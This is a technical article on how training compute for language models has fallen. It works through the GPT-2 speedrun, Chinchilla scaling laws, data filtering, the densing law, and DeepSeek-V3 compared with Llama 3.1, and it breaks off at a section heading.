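Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The early entries cut the text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, which left tokens near the start of a piece with almost no context. The November record used sequences of about 64,000 tokens but compared each token only with those in a limited window before it, within the same document. This gave tokens more useful context without the compute that full attention requires. Starting with a short window and lengthening it during training saved another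 7%.

Low-precision arithmetic uses numbers stored in fewer bits. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the rounding can disturb training, so the speedrun used 8 bits only in the layer that predicts the next token. nanochat also adopted 8-bit arithmetic, along with a slightly larger model trained on less text relative to its size. Together, these changes reduced its training time by only 4%.

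Recent records come from much smaller gains. The 81.2-second entry added to attention an adjustable correction that removes information the network already has from elsewhere. The correction lowered the loss slightly, so the team could cut the scheduled steps from 1,440 to 1,410, which saved 0.55 seconds on its test machine. Without the correction, the shorter run was faster still but missed the target, with an average loss of 3.283. The previous record's code, officially timed at about 81.8 seconds, took 85.9 seconds on a machine the team rented elsewhere, so gains this small can only be measured on identical hardware.

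The contest's time covers the training run but not the experiments behind it. djdumpling and two classmates tried dozens of ideas to save that half second. Contestants also choose settings for one model size and one target, which may make the result look better than it is. METR points out that the list of records leaves out failed ideas, so it shows how far the training time fell but not how much work each reduction took.

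### Whether the savings hold for larger models

METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Several optimizers that djdumpling tested keep slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, so these optimizers failed in the speedrun but might help in a longer run.

nanochat is a modest test of transfer. Its models have roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, and they benefited from many of the speedrun's ideas. Karpathy also accepts only changes that work across a range of model sizes, which excludes tricks that suit a single one.

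The evidence for Muon is better, but it conflicts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that Muon reached the same loss as Adam with about 52% of the compute, on models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer separately at several model sizes. They found that Muon and similar optimizers were about 1.4 times faster than Adam at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion.

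Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger claims to poorly tuned versions of Adam. They also found that rankings can change during a run, so comparisons made before the end can mislead. Their results make it risky to assume that a large model would see the same saving as the speedrun, although the researchers tested nothing near the size of a commercial model.

Developers have nevertheless adopted Muon. 4o4 AI, in a summary of METR's analysis, mentions its use in GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models. Muon worked for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but Moonshot had to modify it because attention scores grew out of control during training. Nobody has published a trillion-parameter run with Adam for comparison, so the size of the saving at that scale is unknown.

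### Better text

Better methods also reduced the amount of text the small model needed. Karpathy's 45-minute run used 10 billion tokens. By the time the record reached 3 minutes, contestants needed only about 0.73 billion, a 14-fold reduction that accounts for nearly all of the 15-fold gain in speed. The source of the text stayed the same, so the models were learning more from each token.

Choosing better text saves still more. nanochat's 4 March record came from switching to ClimbMix, a collection Nvidia made by grouping web text by topic and searching for the most useful mixture. This cut training time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The previous two records together had cut it by only 9%.

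Hugging Face, the company that assembled FineWeb, ran a more controlled test in 2024. Its researchers had a large language model grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, applied it to all of FineWeb, and kept the pages it graded 3 or higher as a new dataset called FineWeb-Edu.

The researchers then trained models of the same design, each with about 1.8 billion parameters, on different collections of text. The difference was clearest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6% after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, another public collection, needed 300 billion tokens to reach the same score. Because the models were the same size, the better text reduced both the tokens and the compute needed about eightfold.

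This factor applies only to MMLU, a favourable test because it covers the kind of material that educational pages contain. Both models were also still weak, since guessing alone would score 25%. Stricter filtering raised scores on knowledge tests further but lowered them on tests of everyday common sense, so a filter that reduces the tokens needed for one ability can increase the tokens needed for another.

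The compute reported for a training run doesn't include the compute used to filter its text. Applying the classifier to FineWeb took about 6,000 H100 hours, while nanochat's January run, which used the filtered text, took 24. The filtering doesn't have to be repeated by everyone who downloads the collection. It also reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, which is enough for small models but not for the largest ones.

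### Growing training sets and the trade between text and compute

Reaching a given level of ability takes less text than before, but developers now train models on far more. GPT-2's training set held 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, including some text written by other models. Qwen3's training set is about 3,600 times the size of GPT-2's.

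Developers have used the savings to train more capable models. They also have more compute, and the best way to use it is to increase both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Models are therefore trained on more text as well as better text, and some researchers think improvements in data account for most software progress.

Text and compute can also replace each other. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss L of several hundred models with the equation

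L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N and D are the parameters and tokens of the 6ND formula and the other letters are constants. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. A developer with less text can keep the loss the same by adding parameters.

With the published constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss 0.89 above the minimum, E. The table shows what it takes to match that loss with less text.

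| Tokens | Parameters needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 3.2 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 billion | 42 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Below 3.3 billion | No number is enough | None is enough |

The first halving of the text requires 1.6 times as much compute, which a developer might gladly accept. The second raises the compute to about ten times the original amount. Below 3.3 billion tokens, the third term alone exceeds 0.89, so even an infinitely large model would not match GPT-2. Other researchers have since obtained somewhat different constants, which would change these numbers but not the overall pattern.

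The equation assumes that the model trains on each token once. The simplest way past the limit is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes through the same text are almost as good as new text. The benefit then shrinks, and after about 40 passes more repetition adds almost nothing.

Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute is growing about 4-fold a year and web text about 3% a year, so it matters how far developers can substitute compute for text. Several contests and experiments have therefore reversed the speedrun's rules, fixing the text and leaving compute unlimited.

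### Fixed text and free compute

The BabyLM challenge, which language researchers began in 2023, limits contestants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, so the contest is also relevant to how people learn language. The organisers score the models mainly on grammar and language understanding. They reported that the first year's best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words, though the tests require much less factual knowledge than CORE or MMLU.

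The first two rounds had no limit on compute, and winning models made many passes over the text in training. After the 2024 round, the organisers found a strong relationship between the compute an entry used and its average score. In 2025 they limited contestants to ten passes, partly so that the contest would reward better learning instead of bigger budgets.

Researchers at Stanford University studied the same trade-off between compute and text more systematically in September 2025. They limited models to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the model worse because it overfitted, memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere.

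Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. When the researchers tuned weight decay for each model size, the loss kept falling as models grew, following a smooth curve towards a limit. From that curve they could estimate the loss of an infinitely large model.

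Their second remedy was an ensemble. They trained several 300-million-parameter models separately on the same text and combined their predictions. Because each model starts from different random weights, it learns somewhat different patterns, and some of the models' errors cancel out. When the total number of parameters was large enough, several models did better than one big model.

Together, the two remedies gave a data-efficiency factor of 5.17, meaning that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss, even with unlimited compute. The factor compares two estimated limits, so no model the researchers trained fully achieved it. Similar gains appeared with larger amounts of text and on benchmark tests. Distilling the ensemble into a single model an eighth of its size kept most of the benefit and removed the need to run many models at once.

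In 2026 the research company Q Labs turned this approach into a public contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, which uses 100 million tokens of text. One of the organisers explained in a discussion of *NanoGPT Slowrun* that they had adopted strong regularization (weight decay and other checks on memorising) and ensembles from the Stanford work. Within a few weeks they reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. According to Q Labs' announcement, which skybrian (2026) quotes in *NanoGPT Slowrun*, an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

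The slowrun's factor of 10 and Stanford's 5.17 each depend on which standard model was chosen for comparison, so they don't show that the slowrun's methods are twice as good. In the discussion, one reader questioned using the speedrun's code as the reference, since contestants had optimised it for time. Another replied that models trained with it also learn much more from each token than those trained with the original nanoGPT. A weaker reference would have produced a larger factor from the same ensemble.

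Training 18 billion parameters takes a lot of compute, even on so little text. By the 6ND formula, one pass through 100 million tokens takes 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Four passes would use as much compute as nanochat's January run, which produced a model at the level of the largest GPT-2.

The slowrun ensemble has 180 parameters for every token of text, a ratio that would be impossible for the largest training sets. A collection of 36 trillion tokens would need more than 6 quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as Kimi K2 has. Developers of large models can still use milder versions of the method, such as a few extra passes over the text and stronger weight decay. The full method suits people with a small, specialised collection that they cannot enlarge, such as the surviving texts of a language with few speakers.

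## Smaller models at the level of GPT-3 and PaLM

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Within five years, models with a small fraction of its parameters scored well above it on standard tests. Better methods and better text explain part of this reduction in size. Developers also changed how they divide training compute between parameters and text, and some now use extra compute to make a model smaller.

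### The advice to favour size

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any additional compute to make their models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer was supposed to make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for about two years. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI had used for the much smaller GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia used slightly less text for a model with 530 billion parameters.

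In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed the compute budget at nine different levels and varied the model size at each. Very small models had too few parameters to learn much, and very large ones used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. Models between these extremes had the lowest loss. As the budget increased, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at almost the same rate.

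"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which developers lower near the end of a run to reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for every run and took some of their measurements before the rate had fallen, which made short runs look worse than they were. At small budgets, the best model therefore appeared to need more text and fewer parameters than it did. This distortion faded at larger budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it does.

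### Chinchilla's formula and its test

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in the formula that the discussion of scarce text has already used:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, E is the lowest possible loss, A/N^α is the loss from too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from too little text.

The best balance follows from comparing what a little more of each would achieve. Adding 1% to N lowers the loss by about 1% of αA/N^α, and adding 1% to D lowers it by about 1% of βB/D^β. Since training compute is about 6ND, both additions cost the same. If one of them lowers the loss by more, the developer should move compute towards it. The best model is the one for which neither move helps:

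αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The published values of α and β are 0.34 and 0.28, which give exponents of 0.45 and 0.55. With 100 times as much compute, the best model should therefore have roughly ten times as many parameters and train on roughly ten times as much text. The paper's two other methods gave exponents even closer to one half. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) cites a 2024 re-analysis that found no significant difference from one half. In practice, developers use a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

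To test the prediction, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. The loss terms below come from the formula and its published constants.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
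| Loss from too few parameters | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from too little text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher had so many parameters that adding more could barely help, while its shortage of training text hurt its performance five times as much as its limited number of parameters did. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and worse on four. It also took about a quarter as much compute to run.

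The test was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla's developers also changed the optimizer and tokenizer and kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. The two models were the only comparable pair at that scale. However, the result matched a prediction from hundreds of smaller runs, so the other changes are unlikely to have produced most of the gain. Epoch AI's essay on software progress mentions an analysis that ranks this rebalancing of model size and training data as one of the two largest sources of efficiency gains since the networks that preceded the Transformer.

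### Training small models past the balance

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule ignores the compute needed to use the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, so a smaller model saves compute with every use. Developers therefore "over-train" small models, which means training them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

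The formula shows what this can achieve without any better methods. GPT-3's parameters and tokens give a predicted loss 0.31 above the minimum. Each of the following combinations gives the same loss:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 350 billion |
| 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 30 billion |
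| 3.6 billion | 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10²³ | 7 billion |
| Below 1.4 billion | No amount is enough | None is enough | – |

Rebalancing GPT-3 would have produced a 15-billion-parameter model with about a third of the training compute. Over-training it would have taken about as much compute as the original but produced a 3.6-billion-parameter model, about a fiftieth of the size. The 3.6-billion-parameter model takes 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP more to train than the 15-billion-parameter one but uses about 23 billion fewer operations per token, so it saves compute overall only after processing about 10 trillion tokens. The larger model is the better choice for a developer that expects less use than that, unless the developer wants the model to fit on a smaller machine.

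The sizes in the table are rough, and the real models would probably need more parameters. At this loss, the published constants imply an optimal ratio of nearly 80 training tokens per parameter, well above the 20 that the paper's other methods support. The exact constants don't change the general pattern that a smaller model needs more training data to reach the same loss.

Meta's Llama 3 8B is a real example. It has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND formula that took

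6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B used more than twice as much, with about one twenty-second of the parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3 8B's training compute would have produced a model with about 77 billion parameters, which would have been more capable but would have needed nearly ten times as much compute to run.

A fall in parameter count is therefore poor evidence of a fall in training compute. The Llama comparison does not show that compute requirements rose either, because Llama 3 8B is much better than GPT-3, and Meta could have stopped training earlier if it had only wanted to match GPT-3.

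### From PaLM to Phi-3-mini

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, tracks the smallest model that scores above 60% on MMLU. It lists Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, for 2022 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, for 2024. This is a 142-fold reduction, which means the number of parameters needed halved about every three and a half months on average.

Starting from PaLM exaggerates the trend. Chinchilla had passed the same mark in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold in about two years, with a halving time of about six months. PaLM was the kind of model that Hoffmann and colleagues criticised for having too many parameters for its amount of training text, so part of the reduction since PaLM came from correcting that mistake, and the rest from improvements over the following two years.

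Microsoft trained the Phi models on carefully filtered text and on text written by larger models, which is a form of distillation. Phi-3-mini can therefore be small partly because of the larger models used to produce its training data, a contribution its parameter count doesn't include.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the same trend across many models and tests. They define a model's capability density as

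density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A 9-billion-parameter model that performs like a 27-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find the effective number, the researchers trained six reference models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters and fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to their losses on the correct answers to test questions. These models were too weak to score above chance on many of the tests, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. They could then find the loss corresponding to any model's score and calculate how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

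They applied the method to 29 open base models released since February 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama models had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold increase per year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched or beat it with 35% of its parameters. In November 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version covering 51 models released up to April 2025. It gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

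Much of this growth comes from over-training. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training text, and their reference models get a fixed 1 trillion tokens however much text the real model had. By Chinchilla's published constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens should match one with about 80 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. That would give the smaller model a density of about 10 without any improvement in method, although it would take roughly one and a half times as much compute to train as the larger one. Other constants give a smaller factor, but density still rises with extra text. The densing law therefore measures how much less compute models need to run, and it can't be converted directly into a rate at which the compute needed for training fell.

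The test scores are another weakness, because Xiao and colleagues took most of them from developers' own reports. They acknowledge that test questions may have leaked into training text and that some developers over-optimise for well-known tests. Because the trend line follows only the densest model at each date, a few inflated scores could make it steeper. The reference models were also trained on the same text as MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the densest models in the sample, which the same team helped to develop. This need not bias the rate of growth, but a replication by another group with different reference models would make the result more convincing.

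Xiao and colleagues also compared several models with smaller versions made by distillation or by pruning, which removes parts of a network. Only one smaller version, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its original. The researchers suspect that developers did not train the others for long enough. If they are right, a developer who shrinks a good model still has to train the smaller one for a long time to get a high density.

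### GPT-3's compute five years later

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025, is a better example than Llama 3 for separating the effect of training compute from that of parameter count, because it took about as much training compute as GPT-3. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, 210,000 hours come to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

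OpenAI divided this compute between parameters and training tokens very differently for the two models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b as a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. OpenAI disclosed only that the model was trained on trillions of tokens. The 6ND formula, with active parameters as N, gives an estimate of about 14 trillion, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI also stored most of the weights in about 4 bits each, so the model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

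Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, which scored 43.9%. It used other GPT models to estimate how much MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute, then estimated how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. This implies an efficiency gain of between 2-fold and 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years.

The range is wide, and the comparison favours gpt-oss-20b in one respect, because it can use compute to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which GPT-3 did not do. Some of the improvement may also come from OpenAI's use of text written by larger models. Even the low end of the range is a large reduction in compute, and over-training cannot explain it, since over-training alone raises the compute needed to reach a given level.

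### How soon frontier scores reach a home computer

In a study of consumer hardware, Epoch AI also measured how long it takes for a model that fits on one consumer graphics card to match the best model of any size. It assumed that users store weights in about 4 bits each and leave room for 8,000 tokens of text. On those assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 4090 can hold a model with up to about 28 billion parameters, and the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, can hold about 40 billion. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models within these limits and another to the best models overall, then averaged the time between them.

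| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

On GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025. Earlier, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium passed GPT-4's score of 31% after ten months. Phi-3 Medium has 14 billion parameters, while Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

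When gpt-oss-20b came out, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, rated it the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer graphics card. In Epoch AI's data, it scored about the same on GPQA-Diamond as o1-mini, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier.

The lag reflects better cards and a size limit that rose by about 40%, as well as falling parameter requirements. It also depends on how people use the models. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs more than twice as much working memory as the study allowed, which would lower the RTX 5090's limit from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. But users who accept slower answers can run larger models than the study counted, because it included only models that fit entirely in the card's memory.

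Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. If a free model on a home computer can match the company's product within a year, the company has to release a better one or compete on other services. The same lag complicates regulation, since restrictions on a frontier model's abilities may be effective only until small open models acquire them.

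Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, so they don't include the small models of 2026. AIMultiple, a technology research site, covers 99 models up to October 2026 with a rougher index. It divides test scores by active parameters, training compute and price, and sets the result for 2023 at 100. The index reached 155 in 2024, 715 in 2025 and 1,468 in 2026.

Much of the jump in 2025 comes from a change of tests. AIMultiple switched to a harder set that year, and the average rose 4.6-fold on the new set but only 1.5-fold on the old one. Ratios like these are hard to interpret, because a model that improves from 2% to 10% on a hard test counts as five times better. The 2026 figure is more useful because it compares two years on the same set. It doubled, which suggests that models were still gaining efficiency in 2026, but it averages models of all sizes and doesn't measure how far the best small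 ones are behind the frontier.

### Whether small models really match large ones

All these comparisons depend on test scores. A developer can raise a small model's scores without making it equally useful, either by choosing training text that resembles the tests or by training on the questions themselves. Epoch AI thinks small open models are more likely than others to be tuned this way, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than in its figures.

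Its own data partly support this. The lag is 12.4 months when users vote on answers and about 7 months or less on the other three measures. A small model can evidently be far ahead on exam questions without being better in conversation. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, compared with 31% for GPT-4's June 2023 version, but users slightly preferred GPT-4's answers, by 1,275 points to 1,258 on LM Arena's scale.

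Other small models do better with LM Arena's voters than on exams. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 1,363 on LM Arena, level with OpenAI's o3-mini, but only 43% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with o3-mini's 77%. Small models were also gaining about 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models. Their LM Arena scores would be unlikely to rise so quickly if tuning to exams explained most of their progress. But developers can also tune models to please voters, so neither kind of score is conclusive on its own.

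Small models may also know less, because they have fewer parameters in which to store facts, and facts are harder to compress than general skills such as grammar. Chinchilla's formula includes a similar limit, since training on more text cannot remove the loss from having too few parameters.

Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. On Natural Questions, which tests factual recall without letting the model look anything up, Chinchilla answered 35.5% correctly when given 64 examples, compared with 28.2% for Gopher and 29.9% for GPT-3. Chinchilla had the fewest parameters of the three but was trained on more than four times as much text as either of the others. At this scale, a shortage of training text evidently reduced factual recall more than a shortage of parameters would. That may not hold for a model with 4 billion parameters, which is much closer to the formula's limit.

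Results on specialised knowledge are also mixed. *SteuerLLM* tested models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters on German tax-law exams. Larger models often beat smaller ones from the same family, as expected if smaller models hold less knowledge, but size was a poor guide to performance across families. The general-purpose Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, earned 23% of the available marks, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, earned 19%. A 28-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained specifically for tax law did better than both, but still earned only 28%. The choice of training text made up for a large difference in size on these exams, although only the specialised model was trained on text chosen for the exam's subject.

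## DeepSeek-V3 and the tenfold saving over Llama 3.1

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The new model did as well or better on most tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Both developers published their weights and a detailed account of the training, so outsiders can work out where the saving came from. Although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, it uses only about one in eighteen of them for each token.

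### Compute and test scores

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters as N, as in *UberWeb* (2026), the 6ND formula gives

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

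DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 took 11.5 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3. The amounts of training text differ by only 5%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token.

DeepSeek tested both base models under the same settings, along with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Llama and Qwen are dense models, without experts.

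| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.4 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 82.7 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 41.5 | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Loss on varied text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |

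DeepSeek-V3 does much better than Llama 3.1 in mathematics and programming, about as well on factual knowledge, and very slightly worse at predicting text. The efficiency gain is therefore a little under 11.5-fold if capability is measured by text-prediction loss, and larger if it is measured by mathematics scores.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have understated Llama's scores, though it had an interest in the result because it was testing its own model. For the post-trained version of Llama, DeepSeek's figures on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA are identical to Meta's. Post-trained DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with Llama's 51.1%, and the two were level on MMLU. These scores are weaker evidence about pre-training, because DeepSeek-V3 had by then also learned from the answers of a separate reasoning model.

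Qwen2.5 72B shows that some of the saving was possible without a mixture-of-experts design. It beat Llama on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH with less than a fifth of the parameters. To use as much compute as Meta did, Alibaba would have had to train it on 88 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it later used for Qwen3. Better training text, or text closer to the exams, can therefore account for part of the gap on exam questions. But Qwen did much worse than Llama on factual recall and text prediction, where DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched or slightly beat Llama. That fits the idea that models need parameters to store facts, since DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion in total.

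### How the experts reduce the number of operations

Of DeepSeek-V3's four main techniques, only mixture-of-experts routing greatly reduces the operations per token. In each layer of a Transformer, a feed-forward block follows attention and processes each token separately. In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 replaces this block with 257 smaller ones called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and the layer routes each token to eight of the other 256.

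To choose them, the layer compares the token's vector, u, with a learned vector for each expert, eᵢ, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

It keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each of those scores by their sum to get a weight, gᵢ. The output is

u + shared expert(u) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(u)

The remaining 248 experts aren't used for that token. If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the same training would have taken 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18 times as much. A dense model of that size would probably have been more capable, so the factor of 18 isn't an efficiency gain.

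Routing can fail if the layer sends most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a number, bᵢ, to each expert's score when choosing the eight, but left it out of the weights gᵢ. After each training step, the software lowered bᵢ for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. In a test, a model with 229 billion parameters scored 46.3 on HumanEval with this method and 40.2 with the usual penalty, though its MMLU score was about a point lower with the new method.

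The experts also require communication that the 6ND formula leaves out. They are spread over many machines, so the machines have to send tokens to each other, and without special measures DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and wrote software that processes one batch of text while another is in transit.

Meta had considered a mixture-of-experts design but chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable. DeepSeek-V3's training went smoothly, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version. Meta's concern was still reasonable, since DeepSeek later encountered sudden jumps in the loss while training V4 and traced them to the expert layers.

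### Extra predictions, 8-bit arithmetic and smaller memory

Multi-token prediction lets a model learn more from the same text. DeepSeek added a small one-layer module that predicts the token after the next one, and included its error in the training loss with a weight of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1. The extra module slightly increases the operations per token, but the model may need fewer tokens to reach a given ability.

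DeepSeek tested the idea by training two 229-billion-parameter models on 540 billion tokens each, one of them with the extra module. The module raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and the MATH score from 38.6 to 39.8, while the MMLU score fell from 67.5 to 66.6 and the loss on ordinary text hardly changed. The benefit therefore seems real but varies by benchmark. Users can discard the module after training or use it to generate text faster.

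DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the network, including the kind of layer-level operations that the GPT-2 speedrun ran in 8 bits in one layer. This makes each operation faster but doesn't change the number of operations. To limit the rounding errors that a single very large number can cause, DeepSeek gave every group of 128 values its own scale. It also moved running totals into 32-bit storage at regular intervals and kept sensitive parts, such as attention and the choice of experts, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

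In practice, the gain was less than twofold. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with equally fast arithmetic but slower links between chips. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 35% of the maximum 16-bit speed and 17% of the maximum 8-bit speed. nanochat's much simpler training reached about half of the 16-bit maximum. Faster arithmetic seems mainly to have made up for time that DeepSeek lost elsewhere, for example in moving tokens between machines.

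Multi-head latent attention saves memory when people use the model. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read. With standard attention, DeepSeek-V3's 128 attention heads would store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers and another 64 that record position, or 576 in total, and can rebuild the keys and values from them. This is a 57-fold reduction, although the advantage over Llama is smaller because Llama's heads share keys and values in groups. Training needs no such long-lived store, so this technique explains almost none of the difference in training compute.

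The saving in chip time was about as large as the saving in operations. If Meta's chips ran at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, Llama's training took about 27 million chip-hours, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

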